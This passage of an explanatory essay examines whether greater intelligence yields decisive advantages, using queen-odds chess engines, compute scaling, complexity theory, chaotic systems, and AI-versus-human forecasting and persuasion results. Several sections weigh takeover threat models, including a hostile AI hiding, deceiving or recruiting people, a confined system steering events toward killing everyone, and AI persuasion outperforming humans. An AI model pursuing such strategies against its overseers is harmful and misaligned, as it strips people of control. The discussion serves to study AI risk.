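Leela moves quickly in all of these games, so a longer time limit mainly helps the human. In April 2025, Kaufman estimated the FIDE rating at which a player would score half the points against Leela at queen odds.

| Time for the human player | Rating needed to score 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 2850 |
| 1 minute + 1 second a move | about 2550 |
| 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2350 |
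| 10 minutes + 5 seconds a move | about 2150 |

The range is about 700 points for the same handicap, though he had less data for the slowest time limit. A person with an extra queen usually has a winning position for most of the game and must keep it while the clock runs. In the 2026 challenge, players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average. In a 70-move game, one extra second per move adds 70 seconds to an initial three minutes, or nearly 40% more time.

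Small changes in accuracy also add up over a long game. If a player has a 3% chance of a serious error on each move, the chance of 70 moves without one is 0.97⁷⁰, or about 12%. If more thinking time cuts the error rate to 1%, the chance rises to about 49%. At queen odds a player can usually make a serious error or two and keep the advantage, but at rook odds one error may be enough to lose it.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz results are weak evidence because players easily overlook things at that speed. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that the bots would perform several hundred rating points worse at long time limits, but he thought a strong grandmaster in blitz plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour. The Jerusalem games partly answer the objection, since Leela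 still beat most of its opponents when they had more than 90 minutes each.

Leela Chess Zero estimates that Leela's performance rating at rook odds is about 600 points lower in slow games than in blitz (2321 compared with 2909). It suggests that handicaps increase the effect of thinking time, because the usual estimate of this difference is about 500 points. But the two ratings come from games against very different opponents. If the comparison uses only the titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is 492 points, and there is no sign of an extra effect.

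### Which predictions held

The Effective Altruism Forum post overestimated how much a missing queen would weaken the best possible engine. It estimated a rating of 1500 for AlphaZero without its queen, while Kaufman's estimates for Leela run from about 2150 to 2850, depending on the time limit. At those ratings, a grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 70% at three minutes plus two seconds per move and about 88% at ten minutes plus five seconds. "Reliably crush" fairly describes only the ten-minute result, and in one-minute games the grandmaster would be the underdog. AlphaZero was not trained to play at odds and might have done much worse than Leela.

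Much of the error came from subtracting a fixed 200 Elo points for each pawn's worth of material. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates only about 70 points per pawn in games against its odds network. At that rate, the difference between knight odds and queen odds is about 420 points, compared with 1,200 at the post's rate. Kaufman has also said that the rating value of a handicap depends on the players. In a passage that titotal quotes, he puts a knight at about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near International Master level, but perhaps 50 points for an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway.

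The commenters who expected a specialised engine to do far better than Stockfish were right. titotal won nine games in ten against Stockfish at queen odds, but under the Elo formula a player rated 1100 would score only about one point in 400 games against an opponent performing at 2150. The formula is unreliable over such a large gap, and unlimited time would help him, but his result is clearly weak evidence of how strong play without a queen can be.

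His more general claim, that some disadvantage is too large for any amount of skill, has held up. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess in his life beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. It took him about 40 minutes and several failed attempts. He avoided mistakes and exchanged pieces, as titotal had done. Strong players with enough time can win at much smaller odds. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an evenly matched opponent in slow games would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. If 2600 is right, a player at Carlsen's peak of 2882 would score about 84% at knight odds.

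So the best engine's lead over the best human in slow chess is probably worth less than a knight, while in blitz it is worth more than a rook. These figures will change as the bots improve. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that a new queen-odds network in December 2025 was about 50 Elo points stronger in tests against other bots. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts moderate further gains from larger searches and from studying each opponent's past games, since Leela's training used a general model of human play.

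### From chess to real contests

titotal wanted to test an argument about a conflict between humanity and a far more intelligent AI system. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared this to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where working out the details is pointless because the amateur will lose. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that people might have an advantage of that kind if they discovered a hostile system early. He also conceded that the experiment gives almost no information about how large the advantage would have to be.

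In chess, the weaker player's extra pieces are on the board from the first move and cannot change sides. Outside chess, resources belong to many people who may disagree, and an opponent can deceive or recruit some of them. Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* add that a clever player with few resources would avoid an open fight and instead hide, form alliances and gather strength until the odds were better, whereas a chess player who starts without a queen has to play on from that position. Chess players also take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still gets only one move for each of its opponent's.

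These differences mostly favour the more intelligent side, but others do not. One commenter argues that real events are so uncertain that greater intelligence might help only on average, over many contests, and make little difference in a single one. Even in chess, Leela lost five of its 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem. An odds bot can play again after a loss, but a side that needs to win a particular conflict may have only one attempt. The more intelligent side's disadvantage in resources could also be much larger than a queen. titotal gives the example of a system that still depends on people for electricity and computers while the world's armed forces work together against it.

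The odds networks were also unusually well prepared. Their developers could train them on any number of games against programs that imitate people, and by December 2025 the bots had played over a million games on Lichess. Kaufman has pointed out that data on which tricks would work on people in ordinary life is harder to collect. Without such data, a player has to guess which mistakes its opponent will make, and a trap based on a wrong guess can leave it worse off than if it had played cautiously. The chess results therefore apply best to contests that a machine can rehearse many times against realistic opponents. Some attempts at persuasion may be contests of this kind.

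## Where more thinking stops helping

When the chess engine Leela started without its queen, it played worse once its ordinary search passed 800 positions per move, because the search assumed a stronger opponent than it faced. In even games, extra computation nearly always helps, but an engine has to multiply its computation for each fixed gain in strength. Outside games, some problems have no method that can solve every case quickly, and some physical systems magnify tiny measurement errors until nobody can predict them.

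### What extra computation buys in games

Searching one ply deeper multiplies an engine's work. Ferreira's engine gained about 66 Elo points per ply, so each fixed gain in rating required a fixed multiple of computation. If an engine discards enough bad lines that each ply only doubles its work, ten times as much computation would let it search 3.3 plies deeper and gain about 220 points at Ferreira's rate.

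*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports a similar figure for computer chess. Across programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. In Go, a tenfold increase went with a gain of 246 points. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess strength in the paper's data, but hardware's real contribution was probably smaller, because algorithms improved over the same decades and the two trends are hard to separate. The paper cites a study in which a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop processor would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later.

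Tests of a single engine avoid that confusion. Blass's *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* reports results for Stockfish with very small searches, and the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* gives figures for Komodo.

| Engine | Doubling | Elo gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 100 to 200 positions per move | 40 |
| Stockfish | 3,125 to 6,250 positions per move | 286 |
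| Stockfish | 6,250 to 12,500 positions per move | 286 |
| Komodo | 0.5 to 1 second per move | 107 |
| Komodo | 2 to 4 seconds per move | 81 |

So the returns to more search rise at first and then fall. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games, reports that the gain in strength from each doubling of search keeps shrinking until the curve is almost flat, although only a few hundred of those games used the largest searches. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat a program about as strong as the best humans, so the flattest part of the curve lies far above human play.

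*The New Chess World Champion* estimated, about 18 years after Kasparov's defeat, that the value of doubling an engine's speed had fallen from 50 rating points to about 30 in a decade. In a more recent thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass puts the gain from doubling at almost nothing for today's top engines. He guesses it would be larger if the rules excluded draws. The decline could therefore mean that engines are close to perfect play, or only that most of their improvements don't change results because the games still end in draws.

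Hex allows a cleaner test. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from three by three upwards and rated them on a scale where perfect play is zero. With very little training computation, the networks played no better than chance. Beyond a threshold, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points, until performance levelled off at perfect play.

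The computation needed to reach perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. On a nine-by-nine board, a network reached perfect play in just under three hours on one graphics card. If the sevenfold increase continued to a 19-by-19 board, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years. Jones's data don't extend anywhere near that size, but the calculation shows how quickly perfect play can become unreachable as a problem grows.

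### Linear or exponential progress

Felten used the chess figures to dispute the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten noted that computer chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, each large increase in intelligence produces only a small improvement in design. In his model, the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 1,000, and growth would be barely faster than linear.

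Some readers objected that the straight line comes from the choice of scale. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. An equivalent scale predicts them from a ratio:

strength = 10^(Elo/400)

expected score = own strength / (own strength + opponent's strength)

Players with Elo ratings of 2000, 2400 and 2800 have strengths in the ratio 1:10:100. The Elo and strength scales predict the same results, but steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same equivalence for game-playing networks, where strength grows as a power of computation if Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computation.

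Felten answered in a follow-up for CITP that Elo is the natural measure of skill because the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes of equal width in Elo points. This supports using Elo to compare chess players, but it gives little reason to think that a machine's ability to design other machines would grow in proportion to Elo rather than to strength.

The difference matters a great deal in Felten's model. Thompson and colleagues' 242 points per tenfold increase make chess strength proportional to computation to the power 0.6, while Jones's 500 points make Hex strength proportional to computation to the power 1.25. If the speed of self-improvement depended on intelligence in one of these ways, growth would accelerate but stay slower than exponential with an exponent of 0.6, and would be faster than exponential with 1.25. Game results can therefore support very different forecasts,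 depending on the game and the scale, and none of them measures how much intelligence helps in designing machines. Felten concedes that nobody can know this for sure, though he finds diminishing returns very plausible. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that forecasts of runaway growth rest on assumptions with too little support.

Progress on some practical problems is measured in units that people already care about. According to Thompson and colleagues, a tenfold increase in computing power improves three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree and predictions of protein structure by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. For the oil company BP, the same increase raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points. That rate of gain can't last, because a company that already succeeds with 60% of its wells can gain at most 40 more points.

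### What proofs of hardness cover

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a problem of size *n* takes *n*² steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle one about 32 times larger in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can increase *n* by only about ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Generalised chess, played on boards of any size with correspondingly more pieces, belongs to the second kind. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position is exponential-time complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go, under one common version of its rules, in 1983. This means that some algorithm solves the problem in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be quickly translated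 into a position in the game. Some of those problems provably have no fast algorithm, so generalised chess can't have one either, and more intelligence would not help anyone find one.

The proof applies only to chess on boards that grow without limit, while ordinary chess has 64 squares and a fixed, though enormous, number of positions. It also concerns solving every position exactly, including the hardest, so an engine that plays superb moves in nearly all the positions that arise in real games does not contradict it.

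The travelling salesman problem shows how much these conditions matter. A salesman must visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, and no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. Yet Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have found the exact shortest tour for an instance with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one.

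This result shows that a problem can be too hard to solve exactly and still leave almost no room for improvement. People found an excellent tour despite the difficulty, and even a vastly more intelligent planner could shorten it by less than one part in 2,000.

### Whether complexity limits intelligence

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes two of the writers who have argued that complexity will keep AI from becoming much more capable than people. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still struggle to model molecules. He suggests that designing minds is similarly hard, so an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it might design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argues that some mathematical problems will always be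 difficult for computers, which leaves work for people.

Gwern fills in the steps such an argument needs. It must show that most important tasks are computationally hard, that this limits any solver to small instances, that the best solver can manage only slightly larger instances than its rivals, that the extra reward for doing so is slight, and that the long-term effects of that reward are slight too. If any step fails, the conclusion does not follow, and Gwern disputes all of them.

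Gwern disputes the first steps by arguing that real tasks seldom require exact answers in the worst case, as the travelling salesman problem shows. A solver can also use chance, specialise in the cases that actually occur, or change the task, as when a warehouse robot with poor eyesight follows lines painted on the floor. Speed matters too, though complexity theory leaves it out by design. Two solvers may face the same exponential growth while one runs a million times faster. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that robots trying to defeat humanity would not need to solve every hard problem, only to have better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution.

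He gives examples of small advantages with large effects. A shipping company that removes the last one or two percent of waste from its routes may save as much as its entire profit margin. A chess engine that scores 94% against a champion in single games would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. As for Naam's figure of 70%, an AI system could always copy itself, so its successor need never be less intelligent. Naam also assumes the system has a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable system might acquire more.

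These replies refute the general claim that complexity keeps machines close to the human level, since chess and Go engines far surpass people without solving either game. But they don't show that a given hard task leaves much room above human performance, and complexity is still somewhat informative. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity No Bar to AI* calls it a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it describes approximate answers to average cases. Simulating quantum systems, for example, is hard in theory and in practice. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, goes further and considers hardness a more reliable basis than intelligence for judging what AI can do. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues nearly the opposite, that complexity results imply nothing practical about the limits of AI or people, because they mainly concern methods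 guaranteed to work on every instance.

An approximate solution is useless for breaking a code, because a key that is almost right does not decrypt the message. Even so, Gwern observes that intelligence agencies rarely attack the mathematics. They read messages without solving the hard problem, by stealing keys, tampering with computers in the post and exploiting faulty software.

### When small errors double

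Forecasts of a chaotic system are limited by information about the present rather than by computing time, because small differences grow exponentially. In one simple chaotic system, a number between 0 and 1 is doubled at each step and any whole part is dropped. Suppose the true starting number is 0.3. One forecaster measures it as 0.301, and another, with an instrument ten times as accurate, measures it as 0.3001.

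| Step | True value | Forecast from 0.301 | Forecast from 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.301 | 0.3001 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.408 | 0.4008 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.264 | 0.2064 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.528 | 0.4128 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.112 | 0.6512 |

Both forecasters know the rule perfectly and make no arithmetic mistakes. The first forecast stays within 0.1 of the truth for six steps and the second for nine. In general, an error that doubles each step takes log₂(allowed error / starting error) steps to become too large. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 steps, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only about 20, so even a mind of unlimited intelligence could not forecast far ahead.

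Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. Two paths that start slightly apart hit the curved surface at slightly different angles, so they separate further on the way to the next disk. The gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to decide whether the ball hits or misses a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting the path much further than that.

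By the same arithmetic, a player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. Reaching the limit would add only eight or nine bounces and require a millionfold gain in precision.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) use such cases in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to question the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people at almost everything. Even when individual events in a chaotic system can't be predicted, its long-run statistics often can, such as a city's average July temperature. In messier systems, the statistics also shift unpredictably.

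AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that the human brain may be a chaotic system. It reports that neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing large in under a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original's activity. The evidence for chaos in behaviour as a whole is much weaker. Neurons can also behave non-chaotically, researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in recordings of the entire brain, and people can predict one another some of the time.

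### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather is the best-measured case. Heninger and Johnson say that simulations have steadily improved for the first few days, but that after about ten days they do worse than the historical average for the date. The usual theoretical limit of about two weeks goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who argued in 1969 that small features of the atmosphere are less predictable than large ones. Errors in a thundercloud double faster than errors in a storm front, and then spread to larger scales.

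This makes the limit stricter than in the doubling example, where each improvement in measurement adds the same number of steps. Suppose measuring the weather on a finer grid adds four days of useful forecasts, the next refinement adds two days, the next adds one day, and the gains keep halving. The total gain never exceeds eight days, however fine the grid becomes.

Recent AI systems have prompted researchers to test this limit. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather, takes two descriptions of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the next six hours, and repeats the process with its own output. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), by Vonich and Hakim, tested whether better starting conditions could extend its range. They compared GraphCast's forecasts with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting conditions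 to reduce the errors. The improved forecasts were useful for up to 27.5 days and showed statistically significant skill for 33 days, about twice the classical limit.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The result shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting conditions, but it's less clear that those conditions describe the atmosphere more accurately. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, its forecasts improved significantly, but by much less than GraphCast's. They conclude that the adjustments partly corrected the description of the weather and partly compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

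GraphCast may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's limit, because it leaves out much of the small-scale weather in which errors grow fastest. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses a version with a grid spacing of one degree, roughly 110 kilometres at the equator, and limits its conclusions to large weather systems for this reason. Models built to represent uncertainty have a related weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS with a conventional physics-based system. All four AI models forecast skilfully, but they don't reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well, so they can't establish how much those errors matter in the real atmosphere.

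So the two-week limit is less secure than it was, but nobody has shown that real forecasts can go far beyond it. Much of the remaining room seems to depend on observation. *HealDA* (2026) separates the causes of forecast error with a standard approximation:

error after time *t* = starting error × e^((λ + δλ)*t*)

Here λ is the error growth rate due to the weather itself, and δλ is the change due to faults in the model. Most AI research has focused on lowering the growth rate, either by making models more accurate or by letting them smooth out variation, which lowers the rate artificially. The starting conditions that AI systems produce from raw observations still contain roughly twice the estimated error of ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. Closing that gap would extend the forecast by the time it takes errors to double.

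### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger describes how skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it away from the disks. They play much better than beginners by keeping the ball where its path is predictable, rather than by predicting long sequences of bounces.

An agent that can't avoid a chaotic system may still be able to steer it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that the more control an agent has over outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. John von Neumann reportedly made a similar point around 1950, telling an audience that people would predict the stable processes in the weather and control the unstable ones.

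The doubling example shows why this works. To keep the number within 0.1 of a planned path for 100 steps without correcting it, an agent would have to set the starting value to within about 8 × 10⁻³², which is impossible in practice. If it can instead measure the number after every step and correct it to within 0.001, which takes only mediocre instruments, the error never exceeds 0.002, however many steps there are.

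The agent has to keep intervening, however. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that a chaotic system stops following the plan once the agent loses contact with it. AI Impacts similarly says that cloud seeding, a way of encouraging rain, would need daily adjustment to keep the weather on a chosen course. Control also takes physical means that intelligence alone does not supply. Steering a hurricane, for example, might take more energy than anyone can deliver.

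Chaos makes some imagined AI plans far less plausible than others. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with machines able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because it would pass through too many unpredictable systems. A system that could watch events and act repeatedly would not need to plan the whole chain in advance. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that the limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity. AI Impacts also doubts that chaos would make people a match for such a system, because people do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. But a plan that depends on repeated correction needs continued access to the world, and each intervention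 gives people another chance to notice the plan.

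## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of a low ceiling

Chaos stops anyone from forecasting the weather far ahead, however intelligent they are. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that randomness sets similar limits on many everyday tasks and that trained people already work close to those limits. They apply this argument to two tasks that researchers can test: forecasting political events and persuading people.

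### The prediction and its conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess an exception. They think the main limitation on human ability is speed, and chess rewards speed so heavily that a person working with an engine can hardly improve on its moves. Most work doesn't require rapid calculation or fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

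They therefore expect AI to "blow past human performance" in relatively few real tasks. In many others they expect a high irreducible error, meaning error that even the best predictor can't remove, and they think people are already "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting political events such as elections, above all when the people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

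Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their prediction is imprecise. Forecasters are often poorly calibrated (events they call 80% likely happen more or less often than that), and people trying to persuade someone run out of patience. The two consider these limitations minor but aren't sure how much to allow for them. They don't put a number on "meaningfully" either. Their prediction is compatible with a narrow win for AI but not a wide one.

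### Why a perfect forecaster still makes errors

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a perfect forecaster says 70%. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. The average is

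0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

No other forecast has a better average. For a true chance *q* and a forecast *p*,

average score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own error. A forecaster who says 60% averages a score of 0.22, and one who says 90% averages 0.25. On events like this one, even a forecaster who is off by 20 percentage points scores only 0.04 worse than a perfect one.

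The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone who reads the local newspapers can sort these events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 45% chance. The average chance is still 70%, but the irreducible error falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to randomness in the events themselves. For an election, some of the uncertainty may instead come from missing information that nobody has had time to collect, and a machine that reads much more than people can would reduce it.

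A forecaster's score doesn't show how close it is to the best possible score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) averaged 0.081, where lower is better, and the best AI model of the time, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101. If every question had a true chance of either 9% or 91%, a perfect forecaster would average about 0.082, so the superforecasters would have no room to improve. If better research could have settled most of the questions in advance, they would have a lot of room. The practical way to find out is to see whether anyone can do better.

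### AI against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. These more often require judgement about something that has not happened before.

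In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Tests for a difference in accuracy from superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

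On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of superforecasters in preliminary scores, but the institute notes that AI may have an advantage there because the questions involve looking up a lot of data. It says the overall results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has even reached parity with superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objections bear directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions. ForecastBench's human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them to make comparisons with newer AI systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have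 found that teams do better than individuals. The benchmark therefore doesn't test AI against the teams that Narayanan and Kapoor specified. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, did better than the price they received. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse, and none demonstrably did better after a correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

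That result somewhat supports a low ceiling. If market prices already reflect nearly everything that anyone could know, the best forecasters should match the market. But forecasters would also match the market if they started from its price and rarely moved far from it.

### AI against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more current comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of AI forecasting systems, or bots, against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

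| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | professionals |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | neither |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | professionals |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | professionals |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | neither |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | neither |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction. Either team could be a few points better, but the bots are very unlikely to be ahead by as much as the professionals were in early 2025.

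Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the typical bot was still much weaker than the professionals. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027, and these results are consistent with that projection.

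AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, which an AI system won for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Entrants forecast, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, and the price of Brent crude oil. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Much of the skill may therefore come from general-purpose language models, which anyone can build on.

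The cup is weaker evidence than the matches against professionals. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, its questions resolve within four months, and placings don't show how far ahead the winner was. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author, who works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, nevertheless changed his mind about AI forecasting within a year and now considers it close to human performance. His main reason is that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board.

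This is a clear advantage of speed in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed mattered little. So far it has made AI as good as the best people, but not much better.

### Level with people or about to pass them

Narayanan and Kapoor's low ceiling predicts a tie between bots and human forecasters, but a tie would also occur if the bots were still improving and had only just caught up. The bot team's score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then by one more point by that summer. The last change is too small to show whether progress has slowed.

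The trend on ForecastBench has to flatten eventually. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a model that matched the superforecasters' 0.081 would reach perfect foresight about five years later, which is impossible if the questions have any irreducible error. If the scores flatten near 0.081, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about this kind of question, but if AI systems reach 0.05, that will show people were never near the ceiling.

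A small lead in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a market prices it at 60%. The market's Brier score is on average only 0.01 worse than that of a forecaster who knows the true chance. But if that forecaster pays 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, the average gain is 10 cents, a return of about 17%.

Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is difficult to do without a real advantage, but it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and big winners are more likely to be reported. Profits can also come from reacting to news before other traders. The start-up FutureSearch, which also bets on Kalshi, had gained a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June.

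AI may be weaker on kinds of questions that these tournaments don't include. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) claims that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions are about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasting Research Institute researchers found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these, and the experts interviewed for the article thought it was still worse than top superforecasters. Long-range questions are largely untested because capable AI forecasters are too new.

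It is also hard to say who counts as a human forecaster. Yann Riviere, who works for the forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats its AI system like another professional who helps him improve his predictions. Someone with access to the AI's forecasts can always match it by copying its answer. If people with AI help count as human, AI can never outperform them by much, so the prediction tests very little. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of "simple automated tools", which presumably excludes a system that can win the Metaculus Cup.

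### AI against debaters and canvassers

In persuasion, AI's lead over people is much clearer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

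The next table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group, and AI's lead over each group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
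| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed opinions about one and a half times as much as they did. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

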